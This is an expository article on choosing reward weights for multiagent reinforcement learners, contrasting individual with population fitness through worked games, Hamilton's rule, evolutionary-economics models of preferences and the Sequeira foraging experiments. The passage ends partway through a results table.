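# Tuning reward weights for the population or for the individual in multiagent reinforcement learning

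## Reward, fitness and the two aims

Multiagent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a computer program that acts, such as the controller of a robot or a character in a simulated world. Each agent learns from its reward, a number it receives after every action. The system's designer decides how to calculate the reward, often as a weighted sum of measurable quantities such as the food an agent eats and its neighbour's hunger. The designer can choose the weights so that each agent does as well as possible for itself or so that the population as a whole does well, and the two choices can produce very different behaviour. Evolutionary biologists similarly ask whether the likes and dislikes that natural selection has shaped in animals serve the individual or the population.

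In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings at each time step, takes an action and gets a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number a little below 1. The agent starts with a more or less random policy, tries different actions, and shifts towards those that led to higher returns. Nobody tells it which action was right, and an action may lead to a reward only many steps later.

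A second learner complicates this because each agent's environment now includes other agents that keep changing their policies. An action that earned reward early in training may stop earning it later. It is also harder to tell which agent's actions caused a change in reward. When five agents share a field and the food runs out, the drop in reward does not show whose eating caused it.

### Reward as a weighted sum

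A reward feature, written φ, is a measurable quantity that enters an agent's reward. A reward weight, written θ, is the number that fixes how much the feature counts. With p features the reward at each step is

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₚφₚ

For a robot vacuum cleaner, φ₁ could be the grams of dirt it picked up in the last minute, φ₂ the percentage of battery it used and φ₃ the number of times it hit the furniture, with weights 1, −0.5 and −4. A minute in which it picks up 10 grams, uses 2 per cent of its battery and hits one chair gives a reward of 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. If the owner changes the last weight to −0.2, the reward for the same minute rises to 8.8, and the machine will probably learn to clean faster and hit many more chairs.

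Features can also refer to other agents. Suppose a second vacuum cleaner shares the charging dock. If the first machine's reward includes the charge left in the second's battery, with a positive weight, the first machine has a reason to leave the dock free. A feature like this, which depends on how other agents fare or on how the agent treats them, is a social feature. *Emerging Social Awareness* (Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, 2011) used a weighted sum that included social features for pairs of agents looking for food. Other work allows more flexible formulas. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) passed the social features through a very small neural network and added the result to the agent's ordinary reward, so the network's parameters took the place of the weights.

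### Fitness, the inner loop and the outer loop

An agent learns from reward, but reward does not determine whether the agent has done well. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may care only about how clean the floor is at the end of the month, regardless of the rewards the machine received along the way. Individual fitness likewise measures how well one agent did over its whole lifetime, based on the record of what happened. In simulations, it is very often the total amount of food the agent ate.

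The distinction between reward and fitness matters even when both concern food. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues had their agents discount future reward with γ = 0.99, while the fitness score counted early and late meals equally.

Once reward and fitness are separate, there are two searches, one inside the other. The inner loop is learning: an agent looks for a good policy while its weights stay fixed. The outer loop is the slower search for good weights. In its plainest form the procedure runs like this:

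1. The outer loop proposes a set of weights.
2. The agents start untrained and learn for one lifetime from the reward that those weights define.
3. The designer computes each agent's fitness from the history of that lifetime. The weights do not enter this calculation.
4. Because luck plays a part, steps 2 and 3 run again in other environments or with other random numbers, and the designer averages the results.
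5. The outer loop compares the average with those of earlier proposals, keeps or alters the weights, and returns to step 1.

The outer loop can be an exhaustive search, a genetic algorithm or a person trying values by hand, but testing each proposal takes at least one full run of learning. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions in one small grid world, each with several settings of the learning algorithm. To avoid this much computation, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a fixed reward that would remove the need for an outer loop. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by running both loops at once, adjusting the weights of agents that were still learning.

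### Why a lone agent may need a reward that differs from its fitness

Singh and colleagues turned the outer loop into a precise problem. An agent A may meet any environment E, drawn from a distribution P. It can use any reward function r from a set R. Learning from r in E produces a lifetime history h, and the fitness function F turns that history into a score. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r in R that maximises the expected value of F(h)

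where the expectation covers both the draw of the environment and the chance events of the lifetime. The set R must contain the fitness-based reward, which simply pays out fitness as the agent earns it. It follows at once that the optimal reward never does worse than the fitness-based one, since the search could always have picked the latter. That much is true by definition. The interesting question is when it does strictly better, and by how much.

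In one of their experiments the gap was very large. An agent moved around a grid of nine squares that formed three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could see a worm only when they were on the same square. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, and the reward had two features. The first was 1 on the step after a meal and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so this feature was close to 1 for actions the agent had not tried there for a while.

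| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned using a model built from its current observations, which could not record which corridors it had just found empty. The model therefore predicted worms where the agent had found them before, and the agent got stuck waiting there. A large weight on neglected actions made it search the corridors in turn. The weight on eating still had to be positive, or the agent would have walked over the worms without stopping to eat. Only the ratio between the two weights mattered for this agent, because multiplying both by the same positive number left its behaviour unchanged.

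Short lives have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, food appeared only in two boxes, which stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so fitness could not rise above zero during that time. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step instead of −0.05 when a box was half open. The agent learned from this small difference to find and open boxes in the first half of its life, so it was ready when the food appeared.

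These results depend on the agent's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. At depth 0 it acted randomly, and no reward could help it. At depth 8 or more it could always plan its way to the worm, and the fitness-based reward was already as good as any. At depths in between, better weights helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. But better weights could not fully make up for every limit. In the version with the hidden worm, the agent got 0.0745 worms per step with the best weights, while an agent that could keep track of the corridors it had already checked got 0.1153.

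This differs from the reward shaping analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). There, the designer adds a bonus for moving between states, equal to the difference in a potential function of those states. The bonus can speed up learning but doesn't change the best policy.

If agents with a social feature in their reward turn out fitter, the feature may have helped because it concerns other agents. The single-agent results suggest that it may instead have helped only by making up for poor planning or a short life. Comparing weighted and unweighted rewards cannot distinguish these explanations unless the comparison includes non-social features that could make up for the same limitations.

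### The two aims in symbols

Now suppose there are n agents. Agent k has its own list of weights θₖ, and θ₋ₖ denotes the other agents' weights. Let fₖ(θ₁, …, θₙ) be agent k's expected individual fitness after all n agents have learned under those weights. Agent k's fitness depends on every agent's weights because the others' weights shape what they learn to do, which affects how much agent k gets to eat.

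The individual aim is, for one agent k:

choose θₖ to maximise fₖ(θₖ, θ₋ₖ), with θ₋ₖ held fixed.

The population aim is:

choose θ₁, …, θₙ together to maximise W(f₁, …, fₙ).

W is the population fitness, a single score computed from every agent's individual fitness. Sequeira and colleagues used the sum, which is the most common choice, though other choices lead to different weights. When individual fitness is an agent's return from the environment, the sum is the collective return.

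The two aims can conflict. Suppose a change in agent 1's weights gives it two more meals and agent 2 five fewer. The change is an improvement under the individual aim for agent 1, but not under the population aim with W as the sum, since the pair loses three meals. If every agent's weights satisfy the individual aim at the same time, no agent can gain by changing only its own weights. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it doesn't guarantee a high total.

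Even when the other agents' weights are held fixed, those agents keep learning and adapt to agent k. Agent k's weights can therefore benefit it indirectly. For example, an agent whose weights lead it to chase off thieves may lose time on each chase but eat more overall, because its neighbours learn to keep away. Abrantes and colleagues defined their version of the optimal reward with the other agents' policies held fixed, which removes this effect. They noted that once every agent learns, each agent's environment changes and so does its best reward, so the search has no obvious point at which to settle.

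Designers who pursue the population aim often restrict the search to shared weights, giving every agent the same set (θ₁ = θ₂ = … = θₙ). With ten agents and three features, this cuts the search from thirty numbers to three. Sequeira and colleagues did this for most of their work. However, the restriction excludes populations in which agents with different weights would take on different jobs.

Rewarding every agent with W itself would remove the need for weights, but Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave several reasons against it. An agent on a group reward receives credit for what other agents did, so it learns little about its own actions, and this problem grows with the size of the group. A designer may also lack access to everyone's rewards. W can be a poor signal to learn from even when it is the right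 score for judging the outcome, as with the lone agent and its worms.

### Social dilemmas and two test games

The two aims conflict most sharply in a social dilemma, a situation in which what pays each agent separately leaves all of them worse off. Hughes and colleagues gave a definition for any number of players. Each player either cooperates or defects. Let C(m) be the average payoff to a player who cooperates while m of the others cooperate, and D(m) the payoff to one who defects while m of the others cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if:

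- C(n−1) > D(0), so that all players do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects;
- C(n−1) > C(0), so that cooperating in company beats cooperating alone among defectors;
- D(m) > C(m) when m is small, or when m is large, or both.

The last condition gives players a reason to defect. When m is small, the motive is fear, since a player who cooperates among defectors loses by it, and when m is large, it is greed, since a defector can profit from everyone else's cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) classifies the classic two-player games by these motives. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

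Cooperation is a single choice in those classic games, but in a simulated world an agent must learn to cooperate over hundreds of steps, and can do so to varying degrees. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore classified policies by thresholds on a measured behaviour. If the measure is aggressiveness, for example, a policy below one threshold counts as cooperation and a policy above another counts as defection.

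Two games of this sort, Clean Up and Harvest, appear throughout the research on reward weights. In the versions used by Hughes et al. and Wang et al., five agents move about a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares around itself. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Agents can also fine each other with a beam, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

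In Clean Up, apples grow in a field, watered by a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches 40 per cent. Every episode begins with waste at that level and no apples in the field, so an agent has to clean the river before any apples can grow. An agent gets no reward for cleaning, and while it cleans, the others can stay in the field and collect the apples.

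Harvest needs no such work, only restraint. Whether an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of the spot:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 point and destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. If it leaves the apple, another agent may take it.

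Both games are intertemporal social dilemmas, in which defecting benefits an agent immediately while the harm to the group builds up later. Wang and colleagues expected that tuned weights could give a short-sighted learner an early signal of distant harm and also reduce the conflict between the agents. Agents trained without such weights, on their own points alone, did badly. The group's total fell to about zero in Clean Up and settled near 400 in Harvest, which is what five agents collect if they all pick as fast as they can.

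## Working out whether the two aims differ

Clean Up and Harvest are too complicated to solve on paper, so researchers have to train agents to find out how changing the reward weights affects fitness. In a smaller game, a few lines of algebra are enough, and the same algebra shows which quantities are worth measuring in the larger games.

### An example with two agents

Two agents contribute to a shared task. Agent 1 chooses an effort x₁ and agent 2 an effort x₂. Both benefit equally from the total, and each pays a cost equal to the square of its own effort:

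f₁ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁²

f₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₂²

Each agent's reward is its own fitness plus λ times its partner's fitness. The partner's fitness is a social feature, and λ is its weight. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, an agent with λ = 1 weights its partner's fitness equally with its own, and an agent with a negative λ gains reward when its partner does badly.

If agent 1 works a little harder, its own fitness changes at the rate 1 − 2x₁ and its partner's at the rate 1, so its reward changes at the rate 1 − 2x₁ + λ. Learning raises the agent's effort while this rate is positive and lowers it while the rate is negative. The agent settles where the rate is zero:

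x = (1 + λ)/2

The partner's effort does not appear in this formula, so each agent learns the same effort whatever the other does. Putting the efforts back into the fitness formulas gives three cases:

| Agent 1's λ | Agent 2's λ | Agent 1's effort | Agent 2's effort | Agent 1's fitness | Agent 2's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

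If two designers each own one of the agents, choosing the weights is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the partner has λ = 0, a designer gets 0.75 by choosing 0 and 0.5 by choosing 1. If the partner has λ = 1, the designer gets 1.25 by choosing 0 and 1 by choosing 1. Each designer will therefore choose 0, and each agent will get 0.75. A single designer who owned both agents would choose λ = 1 for both and get 1 from each.

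The gap widens in larger groups. With five agents, each rewarded for its own fitness plus λ times the total fitness of the other four, each agent's fitness is 2.25 if all have λ = 0 and 6.25 if all have λ = 1. But a lone agent with λ = 0 among four with λ = 1 gets 10.25, and a lone agent with λ = 1 among four with λ = 0 gets −1.75.

### Conditions for the best weight

To treat other games in the same way, let f(a, b) be the fitness of an agent with weight a whose partner has weight b, after both have learned. Write fₐ for the rate at which the agent's fitness changes as its own weight rises, and f_b for the rate at which it changes as its partner's weight rises. In the effort game

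f(a, b) = 3/4 + b/2 − a²/4

so fₐ = −a/2 and f_b = 1/2. An agent loses by raising its own weight above zero and always gains when its partner's weight goes up.

Under the population aim, both agents' weights change together. A small rise in both changes each agent's fitness at the rate fₐ + f_b, which must be zero at the best shared weight. Under the individual aim, one agent's weight changes while its partner's stays fixed, so fₐ alone must be zero, and in equilibrium this holds for both agents. The two conditions differ by f_b, the effect of one agent's weight on the other's fitness.

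Between these two lies a case that biologists and economists have studied closely, in which agents with the same weights meet more often than chance would bring them together. Let σ be the assortment, from 0 to 1. An agent with a new, rare weight a in a population with weight b meets another carrier of the new weight with probability σ and an ordinary member with probability 1 − σ. Its expected fitness is

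(1 − σ) f(a, b) + σ f(a, a)

Starting from a = b, a small rise in a changes this at the rate fₐ + σf_b. If the rate is positive, agents with slightly higher weights do better than the rest and spread, and if it is negative, agents with slightly lower weights do. The population's weights can stay the same only if the rate is zero.

| Aim | Condition at a = b | λ in the effort game | Fitness of each agent |
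|---|---|---|---|
| Population | fₐ + f_b = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual, no assortment | fₐ = 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Individual, assortment σ | fₐ + σf_b = 0 | σ | 3/4 + σ/2 − σ²/4 |

With σ = 1/2, for example, the population settles at λ = 1/2 and each agent gets 0.9375. A selfish newcomer averages only 0.875, because it takes advantage of ordinary partners half the time but meets an agent as selfish as itself the other half. A newcomer with λ = 1 also averages 0.875.

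A zero rate of change can mark a minimum as well as a maximum, so these conditions only identify candidates. Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of Semi-Kantian Preferences in Two-Player Assortative Interactions*, set out two further tests. A candidate is convergence stable if small changes in the weights lead a nearby population towards it, and it is locally uninvadable if no rare newcomer with a slightly different weight does better. A candidate can have one property without the other. For example, a population can move in small steps to a weight where newcomers on either side do better, and then split in two. In the effort game, λ = σ passes both tests.

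In a simulation without a formula, a designer can estimate the two rates by experiment. After training every agent with the same λ, the designer raises one agent's weight slightly, trains all the agents again and records how much each one's fitness changes. In a symmetric game with two agents, the altered agent's change in fitness per unit of weight gives fₐ, and its partner's gives f_b. In the effort game at λ = 0.5, a small rise lowers the altered agent's fitness by 0.25 per unit of weight and raises its partner's by 0.5, so the individual aim calls for a lower weight and the population aim for a higher one.

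### Hamilton's rule and siblings

The condition with σ is a version of a rule from biology. In 1964 William Hamilton argued that natural selection can favour costly help between relatives. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, state the rule as rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the donor and r their genetic relatedness. In the effort game, raising one's weight a costs a/2 per unit and gives the partner 1/2. With σ in place of r, the rule becomes σ/2 > a/2, so selection raises the weight while it is below σ.

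Bergstrom (1993), in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, derived the case of brothers and sisters from the genetics. Each pair of siblings plays a symmetric game, and an individual with a higher payoff is more likely to survive and reproduce. Suppose everyone takes the same action until a dominant mutation makes its carriers do something else. Carriers are rare at first, so a carrier almost always mates with a non-carrier, and each of their children inherits the mutation with probability 1/2. A child who has it therefore has a sibling who acts the same way half the time. The mutation spreads if

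½π(x, x) + ½π(x, y) > π(y, y)

where x is the new action, y is the usual one, and π(x, y) is the payoff for doing x while the sibling does y. In a stable population, individuals therefore act as if each expected its sibling to copy it with probability 1/2. Bergstrom named this the semi-Kantian rule, after Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. In a species that reproduces without sex, a daughter carries the same gene as her sister, so σ is 1 and the rule becomes fully Kantian. The published version, Bergstrom (1995), adds a caveat about recessive mutations, which affect only individuals who inherit two copies. A population that resists every dominant mutation may still be open to a recessive one.

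Bergstrom paraphrases Hamilton's rule for siblings as "Love thy sibling half as well as thyself", which means λ = 1/2 in the effort game. The semi-Kantian rule leads to the same effort, 0.75. The two rules agree because one agent's effort adds the same amount to its partner's fitness whatever the partner does. Hamilton proved his rule only for games with this additive property.

In other games they can differ. Suppose two siblings can move a heavy log only if both push. Each gets 2 if they succeed, a sibling who pushes alone gets −1, and a sibling who doesn't push gets 0. At present neither pushes. Under the semi-Kantian rule, pushing is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, so a mutation for pushing would spread. Under Hamilton's rule, with the sibling's behaviour held fixed, pushing lowers the individual's payoff by 1 and brings the sibling nothing. The results differ because a carrier's sibling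 often carries the mutation too, so the right comparison must allow for both siblings changing together. Learners with λ = 1/2 have the same problem. They will keep pushing once both do, but neither has a reason to begin if both start out not pushing.

### Selection on preferences

Bergstrom's animals inherit an action, whereas an agent with reward weights inherits something closer to a preference and learns its actions. Economists study this case using a theory called the indirect evolutionary approach. In this theory, each individual acts to maximise a subjective utility, while a separate objective payoff determines how many descendants it leaves. Utility corresponds to reward in reinforcement learning, and the objective payoff corresponds to fitness.

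Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would survive when individuals meet in pairs and cannot see each other's preferences. They placed almost no limits on what an individual might want, so altruism, spite, a taste for equality or a fixed attachment to one action could all compete. The preference that resisted invasion had the form

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

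The first term is the individual's actual payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. Alger and Weibull call the weight κ the degree of morality, and their main result is that the stable value of κ equals the assortment σ. A selfish individual has κ = 0, so natural selection eliminates selfishness in many games when assortment is positive. The theorem requires a moral individual to have a single best reply whenever others behave as it does. It also does not rule out the spread of newcomers who behave the same way for different reasons.

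In an earlier working paper, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculated σ for several kinds of meeting. It is 1/2 for full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents and 1/4 for half-siblings. If a fraction d of couples divorce after one child and each parent has the next with someone new, the average σ is 1/2 − d/4. Assortment can also arise without shared genes. If schools teach different business values and a graduate goes into business with a former schoolmate with probability p, then σ = p. In a simulation, the designer can set σ by deciding which agents meet.

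A morality weight κ differs from an altruism weight λ because an altruist cares about what actually happens to its partner, but both give the same condition for a smooth, symmetric equilibrium. If π₁ is the effect of an individual's own action on its payoff and π₂ is the effect of its partner's action on that payoff, an altruist stops adjusting where π₁ + λπ₂ = 0 and a moral individual where π₁ + κπ₂ = 0. This is why λ = σ in the effort game.

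Alger and Weibull stressed that altruists and moral individuals can behave very differently in other games, which suggested that morality would win wherever the two diverged. Akdeniz and colleagues disputed this with a family of games in which two agents contribute to a public good. In the simplest, which is the effort game with efforts doubled and fitness multiplied by four, both types choose the same effort, 1 + σ. In other games in the family, the larger effort counts for more, so it is wasteful for both agents to work equally hard. Some of these games have no equilibrium in which each type sticks to a single effort, and the moral type then passed the stability test only because there were no payoffs to compare. Akdeniz and colleagues tried two ways of letting agents randomise. Under the first, the moral type behaved differently from altruists, and altruists could invade it. Under the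 second, no other type could invade it, but every equilibrium among moral agents was also an equilibrium among altruists.

This is some reassurance that the partner's fitness is a reasonable feature to weight in the reward. The partner's fitness is also much easier to measure than the fitness an agent would have had if its partner had copied it.

The rates of change are less useful when agents choose between a few distinct actions. Alger and Weibull analysed a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 5 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, 7 to a lone defector and 2 to a lone cooperator. Individuals with κ below 1/4 always defect, and those with κ above 2/3 always cooperate. Between those values, the probability of cooperating rises with κ, reaching 2/3 at κ = 1/2. The same figures hold for altruists, with λ in place of κ, if both partners use the same strategy. A designer who raised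 the weight from 0 to 0.2 would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) turned thresholds of this kind into a measure of how much of its own reward an agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice.

### Why shared weights hide the difference

A designer who gives every agent the same weights can miss the conflict altogether. If the game is symmetric, agents with the same weights have the same expected fitness. With two agents this is f(λ, λ), and the population's mean is also f(λ, λ). Maximising one agent's expected fitness and maximising the mean are then the same calculation. In the effort game

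f(λ, λ) = 3/4 + λ/2 − λ²/4

which is highest at λ = 1. A designer who searched over shared weights and scored only agent 1 would arrive at λ = 1 and might report that concern for others is in agent 1's own interest. Yet agent 1 alone could raise its fitness from 1 to 1.25 by switching to λ = 0. The search never tries that combination, since agent 2's weight changes whenever agent 1's does.

The game need not be symmetric in every run. If chance decides which agent starts nearer the food, the agents' fitnesses differ within a run but not on average. If one agent is always stronger, their average fitnesses also differ, and the shared weight that is best for one agent may not be best for the other. Even then, a search over shared weights cannot measure what either agent would gain by changing only its own weight.

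Sequeira and colleagues likened their optimised reward to an evolutionarily stable equilibrium in a population of siblings, citing Bergstrom. The comparison does not quite fit a search over shared weights, because full siblings have σ = 1/2, while shared weights correspond to σ = 1, as with Bergstrom's asexual sisters. In the effort game, selection among siblings would stop at λ = 1/2, but a search over shared weights would continue to λ = 1. The agents' higher total fitness shows that the shared weights were good for the pair, but not that selection among siblings would preserve them.

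### Individual tuning need not produce selfishness

In the effort game, the individual aim leads to λ = 0 because neither agent's effort depends on the other's. In many other games, agents adapt to each other, and an agent can then gain from a reward that differs from its own fitness.

The Hawk–Dove game is a simple example. Two agents want the same food, and each either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way (Dove). The last column of the table shows the reward of an agent with λ = −1, which is its own fitness minus its partner's.

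| Agent's action | Partner's action | Agent's fitness | Partner's fitness | Reward with λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Dove | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dove | Dove | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hawk | Hawk | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dove | Hawk | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A spiteful agent (λ = −1) gets more reward from Hawk than from Dove whatever its partner does, so it learns to fight every time. A selfish partner (λ = 0) gets −1 by fighting back and 0 by yielding, so it learns to yield. The spiteful agent then gets a fitness of 2, the highest in the game. Two selfish agents may settle into one Hawk and one Dove, which gives each an average of 1 if chance decides who yields. Two spiteful agents fight every time and get −1 each.

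Spite is therefore an advantage only while it is uncommon. In a large population where agents meet at random and learn to adapt to their partners, let q be the share of spiteful agents. A spiteful agent's average fitness is 2 − 3q, and a selfish agent's is 1 − q. These are equal at q = 1/2, where the population settles with a mean fitness of 0.5, half of what it was when every agent was selfish.

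The condition fₐ = 0 shows when this kind of commitment benefits an agent. A selfish agent already plays its best reply to its partner, so a slight change in its own action barely affects its fitness. A slight change in its weight can therefore help or harm it only by changing what its partner does. At λ = 0, fₐ equals the change in the partner's behaviour multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on the agent's fitness. Selfishness can satisfy the individual aim only if this product is zero.

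The effort game can show both directions if the two efforts also interact. Add a term k·x₁x₂ to each agent's fitness. When k is positive, one agent's effort makes the other's more productive, and when k is negative, the two efforts partly duplicate each other. Each agent now learns an effort that depends on its partner's:

2x₁ = (1 + λ₁)(1 + kx₂)

If agent 1 works one unit harder, agent 2 changes its effort by (1 + λ₂)k/2. At the best individual weight, this response is just valuable enough to justify the extra effort. When both agents have the same weight, the calculation reduces to λ = (1 + λ)k/2, or

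λ = k/(2 − k)

| k | Individual equilibrium λ | Fitness of each at λ = 0 | Fitness of each at the individual equilibrium | Fitness of each at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

When the efforts reinforce each other, an agent benefits from some concern for its partner, because the partner responds by working harder. Individual tuning then closes a little under half the gap between selfishness and the population's best result. When the efforts duplicate each other, an agent benefits from mild spite, because it works less and its partner makes up part of the difference. But when both agents do this, both end up worse off than two selfish ones. Individual tuning does not reach λ = 1 in either case.

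Economists have shown that such cases are common. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, found that some distortion of a player's true payoffs is advantageous in almost every game. Alger and Weibull mention the example of rival firms that choose how much to produce and know each other's contracts. A firm makes more profit if it rewards its manager for sales as well as profit, because the manager then produces more and the competitor, expecting this, produces less.

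### Whether partners can observe each other's weights

All of these advantages depend on the partner's response. If preferences are hidden and each partner is a stranger, a spiteful agent in Hawk–Dove still fights, but its partner has no reason to expect this and won't yield more often.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models individuals who meet at random to play a two-person game and who observe each other's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in true payoffs, as if everyone were selfish. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in Hawk–Dove means that both agents play Dove.

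Efficiency depends on which preferences are available. If all preferences are possible, newcomers can appear who treat ordinary agents as everyone else does but cooperate with each other, and they will do better than the rest of an inefficient population. The spiteful agents above could bring the mean down to 0.5 because a single fixed λ of 0 or −1 does not allow such newcomers. Visible weights therefore help the population only if the available reward features let agents treat different partners differently.

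Alger and Lehmann found a similar pattern for the morality weight κ in a population divided into groups of two. When partners could not see each other's weights, κ generally evolved to equal their relatedness. When partners could see each other's weights but each agent used the same weight with everyone, the result depended on the game and on how individuals moved between groups. When agents could also choose a different weight for each type of partner, several outcomes could resist invasion, including one in which agents were fully moral towards their own type and less so towards others.

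If two agents stay together long enough, each adapts to the other's behaviour, which has much the same effect as reading the other's reward weights and responding to them. If an agent instead learns one policy for a large and changing population, a single unusual partner hardly affects what it learns, and the situation is closer to one where preferences are hidden. The length of a partnership and the size of the group can therefore change which weights are best for the individual, even when the fitness formula stays the same.

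These economic models also assume that individuals reach an equilibrium before selection acts on their preferences. Learning agents may not reach one, particularly when the inner and outer loops run at the same time, as in the work of Wang and colleagues.

Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, replaced the economists' rational players with reinforcement learners. Pairs of agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by c and raised its partner's by b. An agent's genes set four rewards, one for each combination of actions, and the agent learned by trial and error which action to take. Partners met at random, without assortment. The rewards that tended to be stable were positive for mutual cooperation and negative for cooperating with a defector. Selfish rewards that led to constant defection also did well, while purely other-regarding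 rewards evolved only under special combinations of parameters.

No single λ can make an agent prefer to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in this game. Cooperating changes the agent's reward by λb − c whatever the partner does, so the agent prefers to cooperate with everyone if this is positive and to defect against everyone if it is negative. Conditional cooperation needs a different feature, such as one that records what the partner did.

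### When the two aims coincide

There are three conditions under which a designer doesn't have to choose between the aims.

- **Agents do not affect each other's fitness.** Then f_b = 0 and both conditions become fₐ = 0. Two cleaning robots in separate buildings are an example. Alger and Weibull proved that selfishness is stable in such cases at any level of assortment. The weights can still matter for other reasons, as they did for the lone agent searching for worms.
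- **Each agent meets only agents with its own weights.** With σ = 1, the condition under assortment becomes fₐ + f_b = 0, the population condition. An agent that becomes more selfish then meets only partners that have become equally selfish.
- **All agents have identical fitness.** When every agent receives the same score, any change that helps one helps all of them. In a symmetric game this makes fₐ equal to f_b, so the two conditions have the same solutions.

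Tuning each agent's weights separately can still give a poor result when all agents have the same fitness. Suppose two robots are carrying a table and must leave by the same door. Each scores 2 if both choose the left door, 1 if both choose the right, and 0 if they choose different doors. Each robot has a weight that determines which door it prefers. If both start out preferring the right door, switching one robot's preference lowers both scores from 1 to 0, so two separate searches will stay with the right door. A search that changes both weights at once will find the left door.

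## Choosing the features and searching over shared weights

A search over weights can only combine the features the designer supplies. In 2011, Sequeira and colleagues supplied two social features, gave both agents in a small foraging game the same weights, and searched for the weights that produced the highest total fitness.

### Two agents looking for food

The map was eight columns wide. At each step an agent could move one square or try to eat. It could observe its position, its hunger level (hungry, satisfied or full), whether food or the other agent was on its square, and whether it was the last to have eaten. A meal made it full for one step and then satisfied. After 30 steps without a meal it became hungry until it ate again.

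An agent's fitness rose by 1 for each step it spent full and fell by 0.15 for each step it spent hungry. A life lasted 100,000 steps, so an agent that never ate would finish near −15,000. Both agents learned with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment from experience and uses it to plan. The model treated each observation as a complete description of the situation, although an agent could see the other only when they shared a square.

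The reward had three features. The first was the change in fitness at each step. The other two apply to an agent that was the last to eat and is standing at food:

- The internal feature is +1 if the agent leaves the food alone and −1 if it tries to eat again.
- The external feature takes the same values, but only when the other agent is on the same square and trying to eat. Otherwise it is 0.

Sequeira and colleagues based these features on Dörner's PSI, a psychological theory in which agents need signals of acceptance from their group. The external feature represents approval by the other agent, and the internal feature represents the agent meeting its own standards.

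The experiments used three versions of the game. The first had one food source, in column 3. After each meal the simulation moved the eater to column 1 and the other agent to column 8, which put the last eater three steps closer to the next meal. If both agents tried to eat at once, neither succeeded. The second version added another food source in column 6. The third had one source again, and both agents restarted from the same square after a meal, but agent 1 was stronger and got the food whenever both tried to eat.

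The search covered weights between 0 and 1, which ruled out spite. Each total in the table is the two agents' summed fitness, averaged over 100 runs.

| Version | Best weights [fitness, external, internal] | Total with best weights | Total with fitness-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source | [0.33, 0.33, 0.33] | 2,355.8 | −4,029.9 |
| Two food sources | [0.20, 0.80, 0] | 13,969.9 | 13,629.1 |
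| One stronger agent | [0.14, 0.57, 0.29] | 8,019.2 | 441.7 |

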